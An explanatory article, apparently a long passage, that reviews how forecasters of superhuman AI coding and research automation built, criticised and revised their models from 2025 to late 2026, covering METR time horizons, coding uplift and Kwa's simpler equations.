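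| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Only Lifland revised his forecasts in May, and he noted that his co-authors didn't necessarily endorse the changes. He credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of them. Lifland told AXRP that Johnson had found problems in the model before titotal did but never wrote them up in a long post.

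The all-things-considered forecasts are judgements, and the forecasters published no calculation for them. The intervals are all very wide. For example, Lifland's revised benchmarks-and-gaps model gives a 10% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before February 2026 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2095.

### When the most likely year comes before the median

In April 2025, Lifland's most likely year for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2026 in the time-horizon-extension model and 2027 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. After the May revision, it was 2027 in the first model, while 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely in the second. The medians are one to three years later than these dates because a superhuman coder can arrive decades later than the forecasters expect, but not much sooner.

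As an example with round numbers, suppose the wait from March 2025 follows a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 18 to 128 months. The median is √(18 × 128) = 48 months, or March 2029, but the probability density peaks at about 27 months, in mid-2027. The chance of arrival is 17% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, though the chance that it comes after 2027 is still about two thirds.

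A forecaster with this distribution could therefore call 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman coder and still expect none by the end of that year. Lifland similarly put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 under his revised models at roughly 25 to 40%.

The example also shows why a year without a superhuman coder changes such a forecast little. If none has arrived by the end of 2026, the median moves only from March 2029 to about October 2029, because that rules out the earliest 15% of the distribution but leaves the long tail.

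### Why FutureSearch expected 2032

FutureSearch and Lifland used the same dates for RE-Bench saturation, so FutureSearch's later median has to come from the gaps. Its medians for the gaps add up to 32 months more than his.

The low ends of FutureSearch's intervals are also higher. Leaving out the time-horizon gap, Lifland's low ends add up to 4.3 months and FutureSearch's to 11.8 months. Even at these low ends, FutureSearch expected about a year's worth of progress between a system that could do month-long tasks and a superhuman coder.

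The estimate for cost and speed shows how the forecasters arrived at their longer times. In their most optimistic case, AI systems only have to become 30 times cheaper, and the lower price also provides the extra speed. If prices fall 50-fold a year, that takes about 10.5 months. In the most pessimistic case, the systems need a 900-fold improvement and prices fall only tenfold a year, which takes about three years. For a system already five times as fast as a person, they calculated about 29 months. They settled on a median of 13.5 months, much closer to the optimistic case.

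That allowance is more careful than Lifland's 6.9 months, and it lies between the two results of his corrected calculation, about 9 and 22 months. FutureSearch's estimates for large codebases and work without feedback are less well supported, because they depend mostly on judgements about what AI systems will need, such as artificial training examples for large codebases and better memory for work without feedback.

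The model's slowdowns probably widen the difference in dates, because a forecaster who expects longer gaps also expects more work to remain when growth in staff and computing power slows.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how many months each forecast moves when one input goes from the low end of Lifland's 80% interval to the high end. The other inputs stay at their medians, doubling is steady, and AI doesn't help with research. (These are calculations from the published intervals, not simulation results.)

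| Input | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 106 | 88 |
| Required horizon | 62 | 21 |
| Date of RE-Bench saturation | – | 64 |
| Cost and speed | 30 | 47 |
| Feedback loops | – | 44 |
| "Other" gap | – | 29 |
| Engineering complexity | – | 18 |
| Horizon at RE-Bench saturation | – | 15 |
| Lead of internal systems | 6 | 6 |

The doubling time matters most in both models, for different reasons. In the time-horizon-extension model, it applies to more than 16 doublings. The benchmarks-and-gaps model has only about five doublings, but Lifland is much less certain how long each will take: his interval is 0.5 to 18 months.

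The date of RE-Bench saturation comes next in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, ahead of feedback loops and cost. This strengthens titotal's case for removing the saturation stage, since Lifland could only narrow the date to a range of more than five years.

The models differ most in how they respond to the shape of the growth curve. If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, AI reaches Lifland's required horizon in half the time in the time-horizon-extension model, but the time-horizon gap in the benchmarks-and-gaps model shortens by only about three months. A reader who rejects that assumption therefore has little reason to reject the benchmarks-and-gaps model's date.

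That reader would still have to accept the speed-up from AI help. Without that speed-up, both of Lifland's dates would be three to four years later.

Both models use this step, so a mistake in it affects both dates, as the error in the speed-up formula did. They also share METR's trend, the probabilities for each kind of growth, the research on falling prices and the estimate of how far internal systems lead. Because of this overlap, the gap of only 16 months between Lifland's two medians is poor evidence that either is right.

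The models differ mainly in the separate gap estimates, which only the benchmarks-and-gaps model uses. But Lifland made those estimates, and he also made the guess about real work that sets the required horizon in the time-horizon-extension model. Comparing different people's forecasts from the same model is a better test of agreement, and their medians for the benchmarks-and-gaps model ranged from 2027 to 2032.

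### Is the more detailed model better?

Lifland prefers the benchmarks-and-gaps model because it estimates the gaps explicitly, and he said that FutureSearch's forecasters also liked it much better.

titotal thinks it is in many ways the worse model. A more complicated model has to justify its complications, titotal argues, because each one gives the forecaster another chance to fit noise or to slip in the answer they already wanted. By titotal's count, a full equation for the time-horizon-extension model has nine adjustable numbers and the benchmarks-and-gaps model adds about five more. METR had measured only 11 systems at the time. The more detailed model also contains a shorter version of the time-horizon calculation, so it inherits the problems of the simpler one.

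Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed both the forecast and titotal's critique, was closer to titotal on this question. He would rely mostly on something like the simpler model, with more uncertainty about when growth speeds up and by how much. He would use the gaps to inform his judgement but probably leave them out of the final calculation.

Mowshowitz also found it suspicious that Lifland and Jurkovic disagree 83-fold about the horizon a superhuman coder needs in the time-horizon-extension model, yet enter exactly the same range for the horizon needed in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Most of this has a reasonable explanation, since the later gaps in the second model cover most of what Lifland's ten-year horizon allows for. But the forecasters didn't explain the match, so readers have to work out what each horizon is supposed to include.

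The benchmarks-and-gaps model is more detailed, which has the advantage of making it easier to criticise. Because it treated cost and speed as a separate item, someone could find the mistake in Lifland's reasoning and calculate how many months it shifted the forecast.

That doesn't make the detailed model more accurate. Nobody had measured how long any of its gaps takes to close, and adding up seven guesses gives a better forecast only if people guess the parts more accurately than the whole. The difference between Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's dates gives little reason to think people can do this.

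### Should the forecasters have published it?

titotal works as a computational physicist, and the objection went beyond particular errors. In physics, titotal wrote, people generally want a model to have a strong conceptual justification or to match existing data before they base decisions on it, and this forecast had neither. titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The complaint was that the AI Futures Project had attached one to a popular story and presented it as rigorous research, and that some people had made major life decisions because of it.

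The story was widely read. The AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but began reading the code when the story kept spreading.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors, but continued to defend the forecast as the least bad one available. Publishing it let other people see where the dates came from and improve on them. They wanted more evidence for each part, but didn't think anyone could yet include all the important factors and have data for every one.

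A commenter on the forum LessWrong found that defence inadequate, arguing that even the best available forecast may not be good enough to use. The commenter added that simply extrapolating a measured trend would provide a different kind of evidence from a formula whose inputs the authors chose because the results felt right. Lifland replied that he had tried not to adjust the inputs to support his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

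Mowshowitz accepted the commenter's point that being the least bad forecast isn't enough, but he thought this one was good enough to be useful. He believed titotal was asking for the precision of physics in a subject that can't provide it. People have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and they will use some estimate whether or not anyone writes it down. He considered 2027 entirely plausible for a superhuman coder, although his own median was substantially later.

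The economist Tyler Cowen took titotal's critique as support for his long-standing view that arguments about AI catastrophe need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that the critique was peer review and that it had worked.

Lifland estimated that the team had put about 5% as much effort into this forecast as into the scenario. The team sent the forecast to everyone who received later drafts of the story, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. FutureSearch's forecasters supplied estimates, but the team didn't specifically ask them to check the model's structure. Before publication, nobody raised the criticisms that titotal later made. An assigned reviewer who ran the model backwards would have had a good chance of noticing the faulty speed-up formula. Public criticism uncovered the symptom within months, but readers had already been using the forecast's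 dates.

### What the model was for

The dispute was partly about how much the forecast had influenced the scenario. Oliver Habryka, who had helped with the presentation of *AI 2027*, compared the forecast to a quick estimate in a blog post to check that an idea isn't absurd. He thought that people who forecast something this complicated rely on a mental picture that no simple formula could represent.

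Kokotajlo thought this undersold the modelling. He had chosen 2027 using arguments about how quickly companies could scale up training on long tasks, and a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the results had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible.

Lifland gave AXRP a similar account. Before METR published its trend, his median for AI that is broadly better than people was in the mid-2030s, and by the time the scenario came out it was around 2031. He attributed part of the change to his work on the forecast.

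The forecasters' beliefs and their model therefore influenced each other. This is normal in forecasting, but it means readers shouldn't count the model as separate confirmation of those beliefs. Lifland had hesitated to put a prominent warning about this on the forecast because he feared that many readers would then dismiss the forecast as useless, but he and Jurkovic added one in December 2025.

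### Acting on an uncertain forecast

titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. A writer on AI governance replied that such plans may not exist. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years might take a job in state policy immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could be poor in both cases. The writer added that carrying on as usual is also a bet, and that most people were doing too little about AI rather than too much.

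This argument supports taking an early date seriously, as does titotal's own exercise. Most of the six curves titotal drew reach a superhuman coder within about ten years, because they assume that recent trends continue. But the argument doesn't support relying on a particular year. Knowing that the chance of an early arrival is more than negligible is enough to decide whether to prepare at all, but a person deciding whether to leave university this year or finish a degree needs to know whether that chance is nearer 5% or 40%. The forecast can't establish this for anyone who doubts Lifland's judgements.

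In early 2026, Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms but disagreed with basically all the arguments against this sort of forecasting. He also said that forecasts would have to rely on intuition until forecasters found a trend and most of them agreed on how to extend it and what level would amount to full automation.

### Measured horizons against the forecast

METR's later measurements are the most direct check on the forecast's inputs. The next table shows how the 15-minute horizon of March 2025 would grow at the median doubling time and at both ends of the forecasters' interval, with no speed-up from AI help.

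| Date | Doubling every 9 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 2.5 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 28 min | 51 min | 2.3 h | 27 min (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| March 2026 | 38 min | 1.6 h | 7 h | about 3 to 4 h (Claude Mythos Preview) |

In November 2025, the forecast looked much too fast. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about half the median prediction and just below the slow end of the range. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon to Opus 4.5's implied a doubling time of more than nine months. Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about twice the median prediction.

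Progress probably didn't change that abruptly. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes on its original 170 tasks and the longer horizon on the suite of 228. Switching suites changed some systems' horizons much more than others', and the 80% horizon is also very sensitive to the choice of curve. Some of the alternative curves METR tried doubled it for recent systems, and doubling Claude Opus 4.5's would give 54 minutes, almost exactly on the forecast's path.

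Together, the two results fit the forecasters' interval and are consistent with their median. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would have given a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026, so the choice of a faster rate has held up well so far.

AI help makes little difference to this check. It would raise the median path in March 2026 from 1.6 hours to about 1.8 with the formula the forecasters intended, or 2.1 with the one they coded. Both are within the measurement uncertainty, so the horizons measured so far can't show whether the speed-ups are realistic.

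These results also provide little evidence about when superhuman coding will arrive. Progress up to Claude Mythos Preview covers about four of the 16 doublings that Lifland requires. If the rest take 4.5 months each, his steady-doubling date moves from July 2031 to early 2031. The required horizon, the gaps and the growth of later horizons are as uncertain as before.

### The scenario's pace and the authors' own view

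Lifland's original time-horizon-extension model gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, and that year has almost ended without one. This is only weak evidence against the model, because its median of August 2027 implied less than an even chance of arrival by the end of 2026.

*AI 2027* itself is harder to grade. In the scenario, as Lifland summarised it for AXRP, AI systems speed up progress on AI software by a factor of 1.5 by early 2026 and come close to automating coding in early 2027. Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that its systems had not caused a dramatic acceleration, but that doesn't rule out a factor of 1.5, which no company can easily measure.

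By early 2026, the authors had moved their forecasts later. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the main milestones had moved roughly one to three years later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at essentially all cognitive work had moved from 2028 to 2030. Their most likely years had changed less, and Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance that such AI would exist by the end of 2027.

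Lifland said an important reason for the change was that the first model had overstated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automatic, so not all of the change is evidence of slow progress. He also thought his latest dates might already be a little too late, because Claude Opus 4.6 and the growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding tool had impressed him since his last update.

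### How far AI companies are from the milestone

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks of two to eight hours. Such agents can save a great deal of work, but a company can't hand over all its programming to them.

Even a success rate near 100% wouldn't show that a company had a superhuman coder, because it doesn't measure how fast the agents work or how many the company can afford to run.

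The share of a company's code that AI writes is an even less reliable guide. Suppose AI systems write 90% of the code, but the remaining 10% is the hardest and originally took half of the engineers' time. Even if the systems write their part instantly, programming goes only twice as fast. For it to go 30 times as fast, people could spend no more than a thirtieth of the original time, or about 3%, including the time they spend writing instructions and checking results.

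When a company reports that AI writes nearly all its code, it could therefore be several years away from having a superhuman coder, or only a few months. The time people still spend on each project would be more informative, because it has to fall almost to zero before the company reaches that milestone.

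## The models that replaced them

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can do all of an AI company's coding without human programmers. This is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which requires the company to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers, each 30 times as fast. An automated coder running on 5% of the company's computing power only has to get as much coding done as the company's programmers would without AI.

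The forecasters also describe this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that no company faces this choice. The definition also doesn't specify how bad the layoffs would be for the company, which could be anything from a catastrophe to a change nobody would regret. One of the forecasters accepted these weaknesses but said all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

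### How the AI Futures Model works

A forecaster starts with projections of the leading AI company's computing power and research staff. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Human programmers and AI agents together provide a certain amount of coding labour.
2. The company uses that labour, along with computing power for experiments and skill at choosing them, to make its AI software more efficient.
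3. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the effective compute of the company's best AI system.
4. With more effective compute, AI systems can do more of the coding and choose better experiments, which speeds up the next round of improvements.

The forecaster uses METR's time horizons to work out how much effective compute an automated coder needs. This requires estimates of how fast the 80% horizon is growing now and how long it must become before AI can replace the programmers. If effective compute is growing 13-fold a year and the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, effective compute grows 2.6-fold during each doubling. If the required horizon is ten doublings away and every doubling takes the same 2.6-fold increase, an automated coder needs about 15,000 times today's effective compute.

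The forecast date is when the company reaches that level. The date moves later if the company buys chips more slowly and earlier if AI systems speed up its research. The time-horizon-extension model started from a doubling time in calendar months and then adjusted it for the speedup from AI.

The new model keeps METR's trend and the guess at the required horizon. With the forecasters' median inputs, it also keeps the assumption that doublings get easier, which now means that each doubling takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. It drops RE-Bench and the separate gaps, so the required horizon has to cover everything that separates METR's tasks from real work. The model no longer needs the poorly supported saturation date, but it again relies on a single number that is hard to examine.

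### From automated coding to automated research

In the AI Futures Model, research taste is the second skill AI systems need to take over AI research. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is a system that can do all the coding and matches the company's best researcher in research taste. The company would then no longer need human researchers.

The time between the two milestones depends on how much automatic coding speeds up research, how good AI systems' research taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. Further gains in coding help less and less because experiments also need computing power. A company whose agents prepare ten times as many experiments may not have enough to run them.

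How fast taste improves is by far the most important input for what happens after coding is automated, and there is little direct evidence about it. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI systems have moved through the range of human ability on other measures. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 on the model's scale and Lifland's was 2.1. If Kokotajlo adopted Lifland's value and changed nothing else, his forecast for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years.

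Better research taste could in principle keep research accelerating even if a company bought no more chips. With Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, it wouldn't, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of his simulations. The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* had assumed each doubling would take about 30% less time than the one before.

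### Why the superhuman coder moved five years later

The new model can still give a date for a superhuman coder, which allows a comparison with the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, it gives December 2031. The time-horizon-extension model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth, which is the fairest comparison because horizon growth also speeds up in the new model. The forecasters attribute the five-year difference to four changes:

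| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about horizon growth | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly in 2025 than Lifland's median inputs implied. That figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success. The forecasters say that changes to the model mattered more overall than new evidence.

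The two-year delay comes from diminishing returns to research and from lower estimates of how much AI helps along the way. The coding error in the old speed-up formula accounts for half of the reduction in those estimates. The other half arises because the old formula, even without the error, gave higher early speed-ups than the new model does.

The last change adds computing power as an input to better software. The old model counted only labour, so more or faster coders always produced proportionally more research. In the new model, extra coders help less when the company has no spare chips for their experiments.

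Lifland's own forecast changed less than his model did. In April 2025, he had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than either model did, because he suspected flaws he hadn't found. He later adjusted the new model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, again because of possible unknown mistakes, but also because companies might run short of suitable training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

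### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, thought the new model, with its 33 parameters, was too complex and too dependent on time horizons. One parameter controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can determine its value, because time horizons are too poorly defined. He expects direct measures of AI ability, such as how much AI speeds up people's work, to give a much narrower range.

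Kokotajlo had reported a smaller version of this problem in December. With steady horizon growth, his median inputs gave a date of 2034 for an automated coder, five years later than with accelerating growth. With steady growth and the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa describes an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons. It predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do. The first equation gives the rate at which software gets more efficient:

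dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

The equation divides L by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many.

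The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

C × S is effective compute, E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises. The share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

Kwa starts with AI able to do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which makes each researcher's labour worth 1.33 to 2 times as much. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Raising the share of tasks from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold, depending on v.

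At the middle of these ranges, going from 37.5% of tasks automated to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until September 2031. With the fastest value of v, it would finish at the start of 2029, and with the slowest, in spring 2034. These simplified calculations use constant growth rates. In Kwa's simulations, where both growth rates change, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

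Much of the progress in Kwa's forecast comes from growth in computing power, which he assumes will increase 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He also assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. The forecast doesn't depend on a dramatic feedback loop. With the middle values of his ranges, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only about 2.6-fold, because α is about 0.2.

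Kwa made three other assumptions deliberately conservative: capabilities don't speed up the way horizons do in superexponential growth, AI never automates every task, and extra AI work on some tasks can't compensate for a shortage of human work on others. One assumption, that unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, makes his dates earlier. Lifland told him that the AI Futures Model avoids this assumption because it is implausible. Kwa replied that it doesn't seem so implausible to him, and that the ratio of computing power to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, so the choice hardly affects the results.

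Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His own model gives that claim only limited support. He spent about 15 hours on it, took many of his inputs from other forecasts and from asking around, and based the later growth of computing power on the AI Futures Model. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because there was so little automation before 2025. But the model shows that a forecast can arrive at the early 2030s without assuming accelerating time horizons or forecasting research taste separately.

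### Earlier dates in April 2026

In April, the forecasters reversed much of the delay they had announced in December. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The main reason was METR's larger task suite and its results for new systems, which continued the fast trend since 2024. In December, both forecasters had used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo had expected growth to slow as companies found it harder to keep expanding reinforcement learning. In April, he lowered his median to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

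Lifland required a time horizon of 125 years for the automated coder. In 2025 he had required only ten years for a superhuman coder, even though that is the harder milestone. He explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo would accept a lower success rate and thinks the work consists of shorter tasks. They also disagree about how to count time when many people work on a task in parallel.

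The disagreement has a surprisingly small effect on the forecast. Requiring 125 years instead of one adds seven doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each. In the model, the change delays the automated coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because horizons double faster over time. The choice between one year and 125 matters much more if that acceleration is in doubt.

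### Coding uplift and revenue

By August, the forecasters shared much of Kwa's concern. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how much growth will accelerate. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

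Coding uplift is how many times faster AI tools make a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The simplest version of this method has three inputs:

months to wait = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 months for D. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens if one input changes, counting from August 2026.

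| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The main difficulty now is estimating how much AI is helping today, rather than setting the required level. Raising the required level from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the forecast. The table's estimates of AI's current help range from 1.04, from METR's follow-up trial of coding tools, to 4, the average from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. Those two starting points give dates two and a half years apart.

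Evidence about the growth rate is weaker still. The uplift figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the first is a median for people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

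A reader questioned whether any amount of uplift shows that a company could do without its programmers. If AI instantly did 95% of the coding tasks, uplift would be 20x, but without the programmers nobody would do the other 5%. The full model handles this by including a range of task difficulties, possibly with a long tail of very hard ones. Its estimate of the shape of that range is based on how fast uplift is growing now. This is a reasonable way to use the available data, but today's growth mostly reflects tasks that AI is already learning to do and may be a poor guide to the hardest ones.

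The revenue method uses the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first has an automated coder, then calculate when its systems will be capable enough to earn that much. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Although Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

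Each forecaster combined the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he chose his. They acknowledged that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

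Overall, their forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August. Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo as a forecaster, estimated a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The team also clarified that its dates assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, new evidence from inside Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that its AI systems were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible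 range as 1.3 to 3 times.

METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. The table shows how their median forecasts changed over the year.

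| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

METR's estimate casts doubt on the largest part of the previous December's five-year delay, which came from the forecasters lowering the speed-up they expected from AI before coding was fully automated. If AI speeds up only half of progress, as in the 2025 models, an overall pace of 1.7 requires a progress multiplier of 2.4. For July 2026, the time-horizon-extension model with steady doubling gave 1.3 as intended and 1.8 with the coding error. The early speed-ups produced by that error now look less excessive.

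Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Kwa's equation, with the middle values of his ranges, labour would have to increase 12-fold and AI would have to do 92% of the tasks for software to improve 1.7 times as fast. If METR is right, either automation at Anthropic is far above Kwa's starting range of 25 to 50%, or labour matters more for research than he assumed.

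The forecasters tried several ways of extending the new evidence:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
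| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from keeping only the few simulations that happened to match one measurement. The forecasters had considered these simulations very unlikely, and in a typical one, AI systems already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. Selecting simulations this way is a poor substitute for fixing the model, but the forecasters haven't yet reached firm conclusions about why it was so far off.

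All the dates also depend on information from Anthropic that outsiders can't fully check. The company redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was because the evidence could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, though the company had said in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. She also called for much more and better evidence, Mother Jones reported.

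Mowshowitz was less surprised than the forecasters, because AI companies had been describing such an acceleration for months. But he thought some people were now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He added that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

Naam disagrees with the November forecasts more fundamentally, because he thinks AI is improving much more slowly at real work than at benchmarks. His evidence comes from everyday work at OpenAI between June and October, while METR measured Anthropic's pace with well-specified tests. Both could be right if AI is improving quickly at such tests and more slowly at the work an automated coder would have to take over.
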